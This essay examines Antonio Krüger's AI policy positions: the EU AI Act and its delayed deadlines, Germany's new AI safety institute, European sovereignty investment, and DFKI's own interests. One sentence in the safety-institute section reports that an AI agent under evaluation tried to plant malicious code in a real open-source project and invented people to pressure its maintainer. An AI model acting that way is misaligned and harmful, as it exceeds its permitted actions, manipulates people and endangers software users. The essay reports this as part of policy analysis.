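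A car's airbag also has an easy signal to detect, because every crash involves a sudden loss of speed. AI harms such as a wrong dose, a persuasive lie and a break-in at another company's servers share no such signal, and Krüger has not said what would trigger an airbag for AI.

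## What he wants from governments: the AI Act, a safety institute and investment

Most of Krüger's requests to governments involve research funding. He has supported the EU's AI Act since at least 2022, but he thinks a law is not enough on its own.

### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act became law in August 2024 and regulates AI mainly by what people use it for. It bans a few practices, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses but attaches heavy duties to them. These uses include sorting job applicants, helping to decide on social benefits, marking exams and serving as a safety component in products such as lifts. Suppliers must manage the risks, check the training data, document the system, log what it does, allow for human oversight and show that it is accurate and secure. For chatbots and deepfakes, the main duty is to tell people that they are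 dealing with AI. Most other uses have hardly any duties.

General-purpose models don't fit this scheme because their developers cannot know what people will do with them. The EU therefore gave them separate rules. Developers must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

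In November 2025 the European Commission proposed later deadlines for the high-risk duties, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. Armangau (2025), in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, reported that experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat. Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, which still needed formal adoption when the law firm DORDA (2026) described it. The agreed timetable is:

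- Since 2 February 2025: the bans.
- Since 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026.
- From 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026: the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring.
- From 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027: the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Europe has therefore postponed the part of the Act closest to Krüger's own concern, AI that makes critical decisions. The revision also matters for the factory systems DFKI works on. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), machinery makers will no longer have to follow both the AI Act and product safety law, though the level of protection is meant to stay the same.

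The Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates Germany's electricity and telephone networks, is the country's central authority for the Act. It is setting up a "sandbox" where companies, especially small ones, can develop and test AI systems under supervision (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

### How far he supports the Act

Krüger's fullest statement on the Act is a passage in his June 2022 article for the Handelsblatt Journal, under a heading that translates as "Regulation helps, overregulation harms". He called the planned certification of high-risk AI really good news for Europe, as long as it made developers more transparent and so protected users. But he said the law would be a "real disaster" for Europe's knowledge economy if it restricted innovation too much. He also asked legislators not to obstruct future inventions because of problems that exist today. He did not say which clause would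 go too far, so it is hard to tell from the article whether he would consider the final Act too restrictive. Two months later, in an interview headlined "Regulation must not stifle innovation", he told Corinna Visser of Table.Media that the Act could make Europe a pioneer worldwide.

The Commission had also invited DFKI into its expert group on ethical guidelines for AI, and Krüger told Diplomatisches Magazin that the draft Act took up many of the institute's recommendations or clarifications. In the same interview, he backed a restriction on facial recognition in public and an international ban on AI in autonomous weapons. The Act roughly matches his position on facial recognition. It forbids police to use live face scans to identify people in public, with exceptions such as a search for a missing person or an imminent terrorist threat. The Act could not impose the weapons ban, which would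 need a treaty, and it exempts military AI altogether.

By January 2025 Krüger's emphasis had shifted, and he told DFKI's press office that German and European strategy must include more investment in "safety-relevant technologies" and should not be "just aiming to contain risks with the help of regulation". He wanted money and invention as well as regulation, and he did not ask anyone to weaken the law.

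*Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a white paper that he signed with six other professors on 30 September 2025, is more sceptical. It considers the argument that the AI Act and the EU's data protection law protect Europeans and give European suppliers an advantage, and replies that similar laws have hardly affected the world market or the success of Europe's IT industry. This fits poorly with Krüger's 2022 article, which held up data protection as a European success that transparent AI could repeat. It also fits poorly with an undated DFKI notice, *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*, which reports him as saying that companies with trustworthy AI would gain from regulatory certainty and growing demand. He may have changed his mind, or accepted a sentence that a co-author wrote. The paper is good evidence that he thinks law is insufficient, but weaker evidence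 that he thinks it brings no commercial benefit.

Krüger is not known to have commented on the Digital Omnibus or the delay. The closest thing to a comment is the white paper, which calls for a "pragmatic" approach to data protection and copyright and proposes that a new council recommend changes to existing rules by the end of 2027. Roland Busch of Siemens and Christian Klein of SAP went much further in July 2025, when they called in the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules. Other industry representatives took positions in between. Daniel Abbou of the KI Bundesverband (2025), an association of German AI companies, welcomed the later deadlines as a first ray of hope. For the Federation of German Industries, Khubbeeva and Pühl (2026) asked for "legal certainty, predictable timelines and workable obligations". Krüger would probably support that last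 request, but he might not welcome a delay, which gives slow companies more time and reduces the advantage of those that prepared early.

### The German safety institute

Krüger made his most specific demand in February 2026, when he told DFKI's press office that Germany needed an AI safety institute to monitor the technology and its risks and "continuously" advise the federal government. He said other major AI nations were a step ahead.

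On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, a body of ministers under the chancellor, decided to create a national AI safety institute. Nothing on record shows that his call for one influenced the decision. In Seoul in May 2024, Germany had promised to support such institutes. The more immediate prompt seems to have been Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company delayed its release. dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reports that the German government did not get access at first. The British AI Security Institute did, and according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, it was the only government body outside the United States to be involved.

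Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, give the fullest account of the new institute. It is to test advanced models, assess the risks and opportunities for Germany, advise the government and share findings with companies and civil society. It has no regulatory powers. The institute was officially announced on 31 August 2026. For now it is a "virtual" institution in Berlin that draws on staff and expertise at the Federal Office for Information Security, which handles cybersecurity, and the Bundesnetzagentur, which handles safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) adds that both agencies are also increasingly looking at loss of control.

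A second phase is supposed to enlarge the institute and widen its subjects, but at the end of October the government had no concrete long-term plans for its organisation, staff or money, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Outside proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the British institute's £66 million. Pralle and colleagues favour a state-owned company, which could pay more than the civil service if parliament allowed it. They also warn that a developer may hesitate to show an unreleased model to an institute that shares an office with the regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which could use what it learns to ask the Commission to act.

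DFKI has no known formal role, but three of its researchers, Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski, helped write a detailed concept for a German institute. Baum wanted "a roof with interfaces" to existing bodies instead of another separate centre. Saarland also tried to bring the institute to Saarbrücken, where DFKI's presence was one of the attractions. Berlin won the first phase, but the site for the second is still open, and Saarland's economics minister has said the state will try again.

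The dispute over the institute's remit bears on what Krüger says he fears most. The industry association Bitkom (2026) wants it to concentrate on the most advanced models and national security. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that DFKI researchers want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in workplaces, hospitals and public services too. Testing whether a new model can break into a bank will not reveal that a chatbot gives thousands of people wrong answers about housing benefit. If faulty everyday systems are the greatest danger, Krüger should want the broad remit, but he has not said so publicly. The case for the narrow remit is that a small new body can do a few things well, and that consumer and data protection authorities already deal with many everyday harms.

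Either version would leave a gap in enforcement. Wählisch points out that the British institute can find a dangerous ability in a model but cannot necessarily make the company fix it or delay the release. Krüger asked for a body that observes and advises, and Germany is building roughly that, so others will have to act on its advice. The testing also carries risks. In July 2026, an AI agent that the British institute was evaluating tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to put pressure on the project's maintainer.

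### Sovereignty and the money for it

Krüger bases his case for investment on what German companies already do well. He told Diplomatisches Magazin that Germany had missed out on search engines, social networks and the giant cloud providers, but was a leader in AI for machinery, factories and the process industry, and a "champion" in collaboration between people and robots. In his December 2023 article for the SPD Economic Forum, he asked for "big-bet" projects, in which large consortia of researchers and companies work for years towards one ambitious goal with public support. He warned against relying on fragile supply chains for computing hardware and against pursuing only the kinds of AI that were prominent in the media.

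In the 2025 white paper, Binnig and colleagues go much further. They want Germany to be among the leading AI nations by 2030, with competitive general-purpose models of its own. They reject settling for "niche technologies" such as adapting other people's models to special fields. Training would take place in "gigafactories", the EU's term for data centres with at least 100,000 specialised chips. Each gigafactory would cost €3 billion to €5 billion. They also call for a national AI agency under a council led by scientists, with a secure budget over several years and freedom from many rules on procurement and pay.

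They give safety reasons as well as economic ones. A foreign model may apply another country's legal assumptions in German welfare offices, or misdiagnose German patients because its developers trained it on a different population. A foreign supplier can also raise prices or cut off access. The first two examples are the kind of faulty system that worries Krüger. German ownership alone doesn't prevent such faults, because a German company could also build a model that gets welfare law wrong. Ownership helps if it lets German researchers inspect and correct the model.

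In January 2026, Krüger, the head of DFKI, sat on a panel at DLD Munich about bringing Europe back into AI development. The panel's central message, not necessarily in his words, was that Europe had not lost the race and was picking up speed. DFKI's *Europe's best chance for AI leadership* summarises his similarly upbeat opening speech at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin later that year. He spoke of a European "AI lift-off moment" based on talent, infrastructure and more than 15 years of industrial data, which he thought would be critical for AI that controls machines. He asked for more computing infrastructure and better transfer of research into business, especially in trustworthy AI and small language models. Small models are a more modest goal than the white paper's, and perhaps more realistic.

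In the same speech, he said he wanted Germany and France to lead, and to work more closely with Canada on reliable AI. DFKI has since acted on both goals. In June 2026 it founded a joint centre with Inria, France's national institute for computer science, to make Europe more technologically independent, according to a Saarland University (2026) notice. The two institutes had already worked together on AI reliable enough to certify. According to its page on Krüger, DFKI has also announced a partnership with Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. It is too early to judge what the centre or the partnership will produce.

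### The window of September 2025

Krüger made one checkable forecast when he told the television news programme ZDF heute in 2025 that Europe had one to one and a half years to catch up. According to Saarland University's summary of the broadcast (2025), the United States was far ahead and Germany had little time but could still catch up. The summary is dated 09/11/2025, which probably means 11 September, since the university's site appears to put the month first. Counted from that date, the window would close between 11 September 2026 and 11 March 2027. Even if the date means 9 November, a year has already passed.

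Europe has not caught up at the frontier in that time. Binnig and colleagues described American companies as leading, with Chinese ones some way behind, and this is still the order in December 2026. There has been more progress on infrastructure. In November 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced an industrial AI data centre in Munich with up to 10,000 chips, about a tenth of the minimum for a gigafactory. In spring 2026, Krüger said in a DFKI release that the necessary infrastructure "is being built in Europe", and the summary of his Rise of AI speech still refers to the EU's gigafactory "ambitions". A Bundestag paper from mid-2026 calls for better access to computing power and notes that many AI start-ups lack capital.

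He never said what would count as catching up, so his forecast cannot be strictly proven wrong. Europe is very unlikely to have models that compete with the best American ones by March, but if he meant only that it had to start building by then, it has done so. In his 2026 speeches, he describes a growing opportunity and no longer mentions a deadline.

### Does more speed mean less safety?

Warning that AI has no airbag is in tension with asking Europe to build it faster. Another competitor at the frontier adds to the pressure on everyone to release models early. A short window makes this worse, because safety testing is easy to postpone when the deadline is near. The white paper treats security as a basic requirement, but its section on security covers protecting data centres and models from spies, saboteurs and criminals, not models that misbehave while their owners are using them.

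Krüger's best reply is that Europe can't make AI models safe if it can't examine them. The Mythos episode supports him, since Germany at first had to assess a model it was not allowed to use. Researchers need computing power to test large models, and they can study a model more thoroughly if they control its code and training. Much of what he wants to speed up is also far from frontier AI. Introducing a welding robot with built-in limits sooner, for example, does little to encourage a race towards superhuman AI.

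The reply holds for computing power, research and industrial AI, but it is weaker for the white paper's plan to join the leading group in general-purpose models, where the money would mostly pay for capability. One gigafactory, at €3 billion to €5 billion, would cost as much as running the proposed safety institute for about 40 to 80 years. Researchers could use some of the gigafactory's chips for safety work, but only if somebody reserves them. Krüger has asked for investment in both capability and safety without saying how to divide it.

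### DFKI's interest

DFKI would compete for the research money that Krüger asks for, and four of the white paper's seven authors have DFKI affiliations. The paper credits public funding for Germany's good position in AI research, citing DFKI as an example, and calls for scientists to lead the council that would supervise the spending. A July notice from Saarland University (2026) says the joint centre with Inria is supposed to help Saarland as well as Europe, yet the white paper complains that politicians treat the location of AI projects as regional policy.

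DFKI also has ties to the companies that Europe is meant to become independent of. Google has been a shareholder since 2015 and has funded four DFKI projects on subjects including AI and the "sovereign cloud", according to DFKI's *KI für die Cloud*. DFKI can therefore gain both from American money and from the campaign to rely less on it. These ties don't suggest that Google steers what Krüger says, since he argues for less dependence on firms like it.

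In his defence, some of his demands would mainly benefit others. A state safety institute might compete with DFKI for the same few experts. The white paper recommends that the research centre in Jülich, not DFKI, run the largest computers, although its co-author Thomas Lippert has long directed Jülich's supercomputing centre. People outside DFKI have reached similar conclusions. Pralle and colleagues, writing as legal scholars, argue that Germany depends too heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

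The argument for some public investment therefore holds even after allowing for Krüger's possible self-interest, but it does not settle the amount. A research director is likely to put research first, while a lawyer might start with liability and an insurer with compulsory audits. Krüger has not publicly compared what a further €100 million would achieve in research, liability and audits, or said what results would show that the research money was well spent.
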